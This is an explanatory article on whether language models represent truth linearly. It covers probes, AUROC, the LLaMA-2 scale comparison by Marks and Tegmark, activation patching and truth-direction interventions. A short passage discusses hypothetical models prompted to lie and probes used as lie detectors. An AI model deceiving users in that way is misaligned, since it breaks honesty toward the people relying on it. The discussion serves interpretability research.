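# How model size affects the linearity and layer location of truth representations in language models

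## What is a truth representation, and how are its linearity and its layer measured?

A truth representation is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that differs depending on whether the text the model is processing is true or false. Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and this training does not label sentences as true or false. Even so, a very simple classifier can often use the numbers a model computes while processing "The city of Paris is in France" to classify the sentence correctly. If the classifier needs only a weighted sum of those numbers, the representation is linear. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded from three LLaMA-2 models that truth representations become linear and general only at sufficient scale, and later researchers have disagreed about how far this holds.

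*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) used no labels to find a direction in model activations that separates right from wrong answers. Its method requires a statement and its negation to get opposite verdicts. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network on activations and classified statements on unseen topics with 71% to 83% average accuracy, depending on the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) reached 83.3% accuracy with a linear classifier on a single component of LLaMA-7B.

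### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the kind of model that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

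$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so $x_i^l$ is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers up to $l$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Its number of entries is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. "Activations" are the intermediate numbers a model computes, and in most work on truth the word means residual-stream vectors.

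Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector over "Paris" therefore cannot contain information from the later word "France", and only the vectors at the end can reflect the whole statement. So researchers usually take the activation over the final token, often the full stop. The choice matters a little, because when Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the punctuation, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

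Each statement therefore becomes one point per layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a thousand statements give 32 clouds of a thousand points, each in 4,096 dimensions. The first test of whether a layer represents truth linearly is whether a flat boundary can separate the true statements in its cloud from the false ones.

### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier used to find such a boundary. Researchers fit the probe to a language model's activations on statements with known labels, leaving the model unchanged. They used this method long before applying it to truth, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its use for many kinds of linguistic properties.

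The commonest version is logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, set it up in a typical way. They subtract the average activation of the training set from each activation, which gives $\tilde h_i$, and then fit a vector of weights $w$ so that

$$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ just squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The boundary lies where $w \cdot \tilde h_i = 0$, and $w$ points straight across it. This $w$ is what Poulis and colleagues call the truth direction.

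A mass-mean probe skips the fitting. Marks and Tegmark average the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$), average those of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and take the difference:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

The two methods can find different directions, as a two-dimensional toy example shows. Two true statements lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones lie at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Making a false statement true moves its point two units to the right. A feature unrelated to truth, such as whether the statement is about Europe, moves a point by (4, 4).

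The mean of the true points is (1, 0) and the mean of the false points is (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly the step from false to true. This direction gives the true statements scores of 6 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −6. With a boundary at zero, it misclassifies two of the four, because the diagonal feature also affects the score. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the diagonal feature and gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones −1. This direction classifies all four correctly, but it differs from the direction in which truth moves the points.

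Marks and Tegmark use a case like this to argue for finding directions with mass-mean probes. For classification they add a correction, replacing $\theta \cdot x$ with $\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means, which describes how the points scatter when truth is held fixed. In the toy case (with a little random noise, since otherwise $\Sigma$ has no inverse), the correction rotates the mass-mean probe to almost exactly (1, −1). They apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, so the mass-mean scores on statements from the training dataset and on new kinds of statement come from slightly different classifiers.

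Yao, Li and Liu (2026) take this distinction further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If someone rewrites all activations in new coordinates with an invertible matrix $A$, a difference of means $v$ becomes $Av$, but probe weights $w$ must become $A^{-T}w$ to give the same predictions. Although both are lists of numbers of the same length, they are different mathematical objects. Papers call both "the truth direction", which causes problems only when someone compares directions from studies that used different methods.

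### Scoring a probe

Some studies report accuracy, and many report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false item in which the probe gives the true item the higher score. In the toy case, the mass-mean probe ranks three out of four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75 even though its accuracy is 50%. Logistic regression ranks every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

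An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An AUROC of 0 means the probe puts every pair in the wrong order, so it must have information about the label, and flipping its sign would make it perfect. Poulis and colleagues found AUROCs near 0 in some early layers when they took probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on versions containing "not". Because AUROC involves no cut-off, it doesn't change if a probe's scores all shift up or down together on new material, whereas accuracy can fall sharply. So a fall in accuracy in one study may be consistent with a steady AUROC in another.

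The choice of test items matters more than the choice of score. In-domain performance is a probe's score on held-out items of the same kind as those it was trained on. For example, Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. Transfer is the probe's score on a kind of item absent from its training data.

A linear classifier can do well in-domain by using any feature that tracks truth in the training set. In a set of sentences about cities and countries, for example, checking whether the two names often occur together works nearly as well as checking whether the sentence is true. This feature fails on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though the two names are closely associated. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts the standard result that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated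 ones, while one trained on both kinds on a single topic also works on other topics and new types of statement.

The data used to test a probe can differ slightly or greatly from the data used to train it. For a probe trained on statements about cities, three-step arithmetic is a bigger change than Spanish vocabulary. The claim that a probe generalizes therefore means little without knowing what data it was tested on.

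### What "more linear" can mean

Suppose someone reports that truth is more linear in a large model than in a small one. That could be any of three claims.

The claim that truth is more linear in a larger model could be about separability, meaning that a flat boundary divides true from false statements more cleanly. In-domain probe scores are direct evidence of this. The claim could also be about generality, meaning that one direction works for more kinds of statement, which has to be tested by transfer. Separability and generality can change independently. If probes on both models score 99% on city statements, separability is the same, yet the large model's probe might work on arithmetic and the small model's might not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a single model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work across all domains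 to ones that work in a single domain.

The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction when it produces its output. No probe score can establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The synthetic tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) support this concern, since probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task the network had learned.

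To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers have to add the direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is running and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this with selected attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block). In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers on a benchmark of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. Marks and Tegmark test for a more specific effect, which is whether the shift makes the model label a false statement as true. They score this from 0, for no effect, to 1, for a false statement that the model labels as true as confidently as it would a true one.

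In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a similar split in the wider literature. They list three senses in which researchers call a concept linear: its examples all share one subspace, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it. They also argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

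A linear probe can perform poorly because it targets the wrong feature, even when the model represents the information linearly. For example, researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for the colour of each piece. Linear probes for "black or white" were only 62% to 75% accurate, which suggested a nonlinear representation, but linear probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. Similarly, a weak truth probe on a small model may mean that the model has no linear representation of truth, or that it has one of a slightly different feature.

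Not every probing result is evidence about linearity. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had three hidden layers, so it could learn curved boundaries. Its success shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not whether a flat boundary would have been enough.

### Three labels that go by the name of truth

The word "truth" in this literature covers at least three different labels, and a probe learns whichever one its training data contain.

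Statement truth is a property of the input. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is labeled false regardless of the model's output. Answer correctness is a property of that output, and its label records whether the model answered a question correctly. Deception concerns the relation between the output and what the model internally represents as true.

Incorrectness and deception can occur separately. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" out of ignorance, the answer is incorrect but not deceptive. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" because it was prompted to lie, the answer is both incorrect and deceptive. If it wrongly represents Sydney as the capital and is prompted to lie, it might answer "Canberra", which is deceptive but correct.

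Marks and Tegmark consider only factual statements. They set aside correct question-answering, dishonest expressions of opinion, and compliance (their example is a model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one). Li and colleagues instead label question-and-answer pairs, and Poulis and colleagues list research on the correctness of models' outputs as a separate line of work.

A result for one label need not hold for another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarizes a study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed to transfer between different kinds of tasks. This finding concerns answers, so it doesn't settle whether there is a general truth direction for statements. Results for deception can differ even more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work showing that when a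 prompt explicitly tells a model to deceive, probes can track the output the model was told to give instead of the facts. Evidence that truth directions for statements become more general with model size would therefore not show that lie detectors do too.

### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" usually means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers add parameters by making the residual stream wider or the stack of layers deeper, usually both, and they often change the amount of training text as well. These quantities are only loosely related across the four models that Poulis and colleagues probed. The last column gives the position of layer 20 as a fraction of each model's depth.

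| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Layer 20 as a fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 2.1 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.2 billion | 28 | 3,072 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 8.9 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 0.48 |

Gemma-2-9b, the largest model here, has ten more layers than Llama-3.1-8B but a narrower residual stream. If its truth probes did better, the reason could be its parameter count or its depth, but probably not its width. Width also matters because *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fit even random labels when there are enough dimensions.

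Training data can affect linearity even when model size stays the same. Lee and colleagues' survey cites work on two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that found linear representations for relations between things often mentioned together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. A model trained on more text has seen more facts often, so if larger models are also trained on more text, part of the apparent effect of size could come from the training data.

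### Comparing layers, and finding the best one

Because of the differences in the table's last column, researchers compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 20 is three-quarters of the way through the smallest model but not yet halfway through the largest, so saying that truth "appears at layer 20" in both would suggest a similarity that may not exist. However, using relative depth assumes that a deeper model stretches the same sequence of computations over more layers. If recalling a fact instead takes the same number of layers in every model, the absolute layer number is the better guide, and relative depth will make the signal seem to move earlier as models get deeper.

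The peak layer is the one where a stated probe score is highest. Finding it means training a probe at every layer, as Poulis and colleagues and *LUMOS* (2026) do. *LUMOS* selects the layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set, a sensible precaution because picking the layer on the final test data will overstate the score.

Many studies test only some of the layers. Azaria and Mitchell tested five out of 32. For OPT-6.7b, one of their two models, average accuracy was 65.2% at layer 16, 71.0% at layer 20, 68.9% at layer 24, 65.1% at layer 28 and 64.5% at the last layer. Layer 20 was the best of these, but the real peak could easily be at layer 18 or 22. It could also be earlier than layer 16, since they tested no layer before that. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise reports the best of six preset layers.

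Other researchers choose a layer without using probe scores. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran a model on a true statement, stored its activations, then ran it on a false statement and swapped in the stored activations one at a time to see which swaps pushed the output towards "TRUE". Based on the results, they chose layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. Patching locates activations that affect the output, which is a good reason to study a layer, but probes may do better at another layer. Poulis and colleagues describe a method from earlier studies that picks the layer where the average true and false activations are farthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. When they computed this ratio, it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

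Even a properly measured peak layer can be nearly meaningless. On easy statements, probe scores often reach nearly 1 in early layers and stay there. If ten layers in a row score between 0.995 and 1, noise determines which one is highest. Peaks are worth comparing across models only when the scores around them clearly vary and both models are scored with the same metric on the same kind of statement.

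## Where does the claim that truth becomes linear with scale come from?

Marks and Tegmark added the condition about scale when they revised their paper. In the abstract of their 2023 workshop version, they wrote that language models linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements, without any condition about size. In the version they published at the Conference on Language Modeling in August 2024, they restricted the conclusion to models "at sufficient scale". That version compares three LLaMA-2 models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They report plots and probe scores for all three models, but report interventions, which test whether a direction affects the model's output, only for the larger two.

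### The datasets

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different kinds of statement, not how many hard facts it can label. They therefore wrote statements that their models would very likely understand. This is a sensible choice for comparing model sizes, because a probe on a small model could otherwise fail just because the model never learned the facts.

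| Dataset | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The same statements with "not" | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | 354 |
| Negated translations | The same statements with "not" | 354 |
| Larger than | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four." | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | The same comparisons with "smaller" | 1,980 |
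| City conjunctions | Two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | Two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |
| Companies | Claims about companies, from Azaria and Mitchell | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Statements by GPT-3 that people labeled | 4,450 |
| Counterfact | Assorted factual recall | 31,960 |
| Likely | Nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 |

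The first eight are the curated datasets, and several details of their construction keep a probe from succeeding by a shortcut. False city statements name countries sampled at the same frequencies as in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous translations. Each half of a conjunction is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), and each half of a disjunction with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.29), so both kinds of statement are true half the time.

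The number comparisons use the 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten. That gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, and each dataset contains all of them. Each pair that makes a true statement in one dataset makes a false statement in the other. The datasets leave out smaller numbers because the original LLaMA-13B represents the gap between one and ten as considerably larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, and that variation would have dominated the plots.

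The eight carefully curated datasets cover only three topics: cities, Spanish words and two-digit numbers. The next three cover more topics but are messier. For example, one of the common claims, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", is labeled true.

The "likely" dataset is a control for plausibility, because true sentences are often more probable than false ones and a supposed truth direction might really be a direction for plausible text. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages can learn to detect plausible text but not factual truth.

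The negated datasets also help separate truth from plausible text. Truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text at .85 for the city statements and .95 for the Spanish translation statements. When the statements contain "not", the correlations become −.63 and −.89, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that detects plausible text should therefore do worse than chance on negated statements.

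### How patching picked the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which token and layer to study. They gave the model two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the last statement true. They then swapped vectors from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago one, one token and layer at a time, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token. This showed where replacing a single vector pushes the answer towards "TRUE".

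In LLaMA-2-13B, the vectors with a large effect on the answer fell in three places. Those over the city name probably just encode which city it is. Those at the very end of the prompt already contain the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step to them directly, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE". The remaining vectors were over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that these store the statement's truth value, since they affect the answer and come late enough to reflect the whole statement. Researchers studying sentiment had already noticed that models collect information about a clause at its closing punctuation.

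For each model, the plots and probes use the latest layer at which this end-of-statement group appears, which is layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. The comparison between sizes therefore uses only one layer per model, and the chosen layers may not be equally suitable for probing.

Patching also has limits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching the other way finds activations necessary to maintain it. Marks and Tegmark did the former, if the true prompt counts as the clean one. Their map shows where one vector is enough to shift the answer, but other vectors could carry the same information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different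 interpretations. It recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping in a similar token, as with Chicago and Toronto.

Marks and Tegmark patched LLaMA-2-7B, 13B and 70B on city statements and on Spanish translations. The two smaller models collected information at the final punctuation in both cases, but 70B did so only for the cities. The final punctuation is therefore a well-supported place to look for truth in the smaller models, but only sometimes in 70B. If anything, looking there should put 70B at a disadvantage in a comparison, which makes its good results on translations more impressive.

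### What the plots look like at each size

After choosing a location in each model, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations there using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. PCA does not use the true and false labels. If true and false statements still separate in a plot of the top two components, then truth is among the biggest differences between the statements as the model represents them. For these plots, the model received each statement alone, without the labeled examples used in patching, so nothing in the input indicated that truth was relevant.

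LLaMA-2-13B and 70B both clearly separated true from false statements in the curated datasets. Different datasets often shared the same direction of separation. In 13B, the first component of the city statements also separated true from false in other datasets, including some of the uncurated ones. But the direction was not always shared, and model size made a visible difference on the number comparisons.

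Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2's representations of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in both datasets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction.

A direction that encodes whether the first number is bigger could explain the result for 13B. "Ninety is larger than sixty" is true and "ninety is smaller than sixty" is false, both because ninety is the bigger number. Along such a direction, true "larger than" statements would lie at one end and true "smaller than" statements at the other.

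Marks and Tegmark explain such cases with two features. One, $f_+$, goes with truth in both datasets, while the other, $f_-$, goes with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. A little algebra shows how the two combine. Suppose $f_+$ and $f_-$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that going from false to true moves the activation by $a f_+ + b f_-$ in one dataset and by $a f_+ - b f_-$ in the other. The angle $\phi$ between these two moves satisfies

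$$\cos\phi = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If $a$ is zero, the cosine is −1 and the datasets separate in opposite directions, as the number comparisons do in 13B. If $b$ is zero, the cosine is 1 and they separate in the same direction, as in 70B. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the two directions are at right angles. Marks and Tegmark also found right angles for cities and negated cities at layer 12 of 13B, where $f_-$ might be something like "these two names are closely associated". Within 13B, the directions for these two datasets change from opposite in early layers to aligned in later ones.

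The plots are consistent with the shared feature growing relative to the others as models get bigger. They are weaker evidence about whether the shared feature exists, because a plot of two components shows only the features with the most variance. A smaller model could have a usable truth direction that accounts for less of the variance and does not appear in the plot, so one has to train probes to find out.

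### Whether probes transfer better in larger models

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on five collections: cities, cities with their negations, "larger than", "larger than" with "smaller than", and the "likely" text. They then tested each probe on all eleven true/false datasets. They used logistic regression, mass-mean probes, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. They also trained logistic regression on each test dataset itself as an upper bound.

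Probes generalized better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes trained on the two number datasets classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy under all three of Marks and Tegmark's methods, even though the number comparisons and the translations share neither vocabulary nor sentence structure. At 7B, generalization was weaker, and mass-mean probes did worse than the other two kinds, a gap that closed in the larger models.

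The 95% figure also changes how to read the plots. In 13B, the two number datasets separate in opposite directions, yet a probe trained on both finds a direction that works on Spanish vocabulary. The shared truth feature must therefore already be present in 13B, and the 13B and 70B plots differ mostly in how prominent it is. On this evidence, the generality that a probe can detect changes mainly between 7B and 13B.

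How well a probe generalized depended on its training data as well as on model size. Adding negated statements about cities to the original city statements helped, largely because the probes then did better on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements helped too, even though neither dataset resembles the rest. The two-feature account predicts this, because a feature that goes with truth in one half of the training data and with falsehood in the other half doesn't help the probe. So how general truth appears to be in a given model depends partly on the probe's training data. Truth might look more general in a small model if the training data were more varied, and less general in a large model if the data were less varied.

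The control probes, trained on "likely" text, did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict. The truth probes therefore use more than plausibility. Prompting the models with labeled examples was a surprisingly weak baseline, even after Marks and Tegmark set the threshold so that half the statements were classified as true, so a model's poor answers don't prove that its activations lack the information.

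Contrary to the trend, the mass-mean probe trained on cities and negated cities performed poorly on the largest model (70B), although the one trained on both number datasets performed well. Marks and Tegmark list this as an unanswered question.

### What happens when the direction is added to the activations

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations of false statements and subtracted them from those of true ones. They did this at every vector in the end-of-statement group that patching had identified. Each test statement came after two labeled examples. The test statements were all about Spanish translations, so directions trained on cities or numbers had to work on a topic they were not trained on.

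The measure is the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements, with a plus sign for true statements, a minus sign for false ones, and a star for values after the intervention. The two effects are

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false→true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}, \qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true→false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}$$

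For example, if a hypothetical model's score averages 0.6 on true statements and −0.4 on false ones, the gap is 1. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.1, it closes half the gap, so the NIE is 0.5. If subtracting the direction lowers the average for true statements from 0.6 to −0.3, the NIE is 0.9. An NIE slightly above 1 means that the intervention moved the average slightly past that of unaltered statements with the opposite label. Because the NIE is a fraction of each model's own gap, a model doesn't get a higher NIE just by labeling statements more confidently.

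| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities + negated | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities + negated | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities + negated | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
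| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger + smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger + smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger + smaller than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Likely | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

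Judged by logistic regression alone, model size has a large effect. From 13B to 70B, the direction trained on cities goes from .13 to .55 for false→true and from .19 to .99 for true→false. Averaged over the four true/false training sets, logistic regression rises from .20 to .58 for false→true and from .28 to .99 for true→false. CCS also rises in every case.

The mass-mean directions are evidence against a simple trend. The effect of the direction trained on cities falls from .77 to .58 and from .90 to .89. The effect of the direction trained on cities and negated cities also falls, but only slightly. The averages over the four training sets rise from .65 to .68 and from .80 to .97, but the directions trained on number comparisons account for all of that increase. Five of the eight mass-mean effects are smaller at 70B.

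So 13B already has directions that strongly affect how it labels statements, and logistic regression mostly fails to find them. What changes at 70B may be that the choice of method stops mattering so much. Part of the reason could be the way Marks and Tegmark set the size of each step. They scaled every direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a mass-mean probe this step is the whole difference between the means, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. For a logistic regression with weights $w$ it works out as

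$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

which is only the part of that difference lying along $w$. The further $w$ points away from the difference of means, the shorter the step. In the toy example where the means differ by (2, 0) and logistic regression finds (1, −1), the step is (1, −1). It moves a point one unit along the axis on which truth moves it by two. If the two directions are far apart in 13B and close together in 70B, logistic regression would have a larger effect in 70B even if the models used truth in exactly the same way. Measuring the angle between the directions in each model would be a direct check.

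The number comparisons produced a result that the two-feature account does not predict. In 13B, adding "smaller than" to the training data cut the mass-mean effects from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53, although it made probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Under the two-feature account, averaging over both datasets cancels $f_-$ and leaves $f_+$ unchanged, so the effect would stay the same if only $f_+$ mattered to the model's answer. $f_-$ must therefore also influence how 13B labels Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising and do not explain it.

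The control also provides weaker support here than it did for transfer. The mass-mean direction from "likely" text, which contains no true or false statements, has false→true effects of .70 in 13B and .68 in 70B. The 70B effect is larger than the .58 for the direction trained on cities. Marks and Tegmark point to the correlation of .95 between truth and probability in the Spanish translations, so making a false translation seem more plausible could have much the same effect as making it seem true. Only the true→false effects at 70B clearly distinguish the two, since the mass-mean effect is .27 when trained on "likely" text and .89 to 1.03 when trained on true/false data. Negated translations would be a much better test because the correlation there is strongly negative.

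### What the study can support

The plots differ at each of the three sizes, the probe results differ mainly between 7B and the two larger models, and the interventions compare only 13B with 70B. The study has no intervention results for 7B, so it doesn't show whether the smallest model lacks a truth direction that affects its output or has one that is hard to isolate with probes.

Marks and Tegmark also tested only one model of each size, so a difference between two models may not be due to size. Three models are also too few to show whether truth directions become general gradually or at some threshold. All three belong to the LLaMA-2 family, a limitation that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Later papers tested other models. *Truth is Universal* reports a shared two-dimensional structure in LLaMA and Gemma models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has consistent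 truth directions, and that more capable models have stronger ones.

Using a single layer per model is less of a concern for the plots than for the other results. Marks and Tegmark say their qualitative results do not depend on which layer they choose, from early-middle to late-middle. But a modest difference in probe accuracy or NIE between two models could still depend on which layer they used in each.

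Using simple statements makes the comparison of model sizes fairer. But nearly every true statement in the curated datasets is also commonly believed and verifiable, so these tests can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for common belief or verifiability.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that, at sufficient scale, language models linearly represent whether factual statements are true. This is well supported for simple facts in the 13B and 70B models, mostly by the transfer results. Their explanation of why size matters is more tentative. They suggest that larger models develop more general abstractions: surface features in small models, then intermediate concepts such as "close association", then something like truth. The plots of number comparisons fit this sequence well, but they cover only one pair of datasets at three model sizes.

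Summaries of the study tend to omit this distinction. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes "weak or inconsistent truth structure" in smaller LLaMA-2 models and a geometry that develops only once models are large enough for abstract concepts. But the study included only one smaller model, with 7 billion parameters.

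## Which layers of a single model carry the truth signal?

The layers that carry the truth signal in a single model depend on the kind of statement. At a given layer, a probe may separate true from false for one kind of statement but fail on another. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at a series of layers and found no useful structure in the earliest ones. True and false statements separated quickly in the early-middle layers, but later for more complicated statements, such as two claims joined by "and".

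City statements and their negations show most clearly how the choice of layer matters. The directions that separate true from false in the two sets are opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles at layer 12 of 40, and aligned in later layers. A probe trained only on the statements without "not" would therefore misclassify the negated ones in early layers, do little better than chance around layer 12, and classify them correctly later. Its accuracy on statements without "not" would not reveal these differences.

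In one interpretation Marks and Tegmark offer, early layers compute the "close association" between city and country, and later layers compute something more abstract that correlates with truth in both datasets. The plots show how the axes turn, but they don't identify either feature.

### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

*Truth is Universal* puts the same idea into a formula. Statement $j$ in dataset $i$ has a truth label $\tau_{ij}$, which is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The dataset has a polarity $p_i$, which is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The formula approximates each activation as

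$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation of the dataset. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent truth direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. A least-squares fit finds both vectors, using equal numbers of statements from each topic.

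For city statements, the product $\tau_{ij} p_i$ is +1 when the country is right for the city and −1 when it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So $t_P$ corresponds to "close association" in the formula. It is not a direction for polarity, which could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones because they all have the same polarity.

With a little algebra, the formula also explains why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Going from false to true moves an affirmative statement by $2(t_G + t_P)$ and a negated one by $2(t_G - t_P)$. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$, so the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

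$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

The cross terms cancel, so this holds for any angle between the two vectors. The probe ranks negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, at chance level if they are equally long, and backwards if $t_G$ is shorter. Logistic regression will find a somewhat different direction, but it can fail in the same way because affirmative data does not distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$.

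*Truth is Universal* tests truth directions at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B. The general truth direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A direction trained only on affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated statements. After $t_G$ and $t_P$ were removed from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics.

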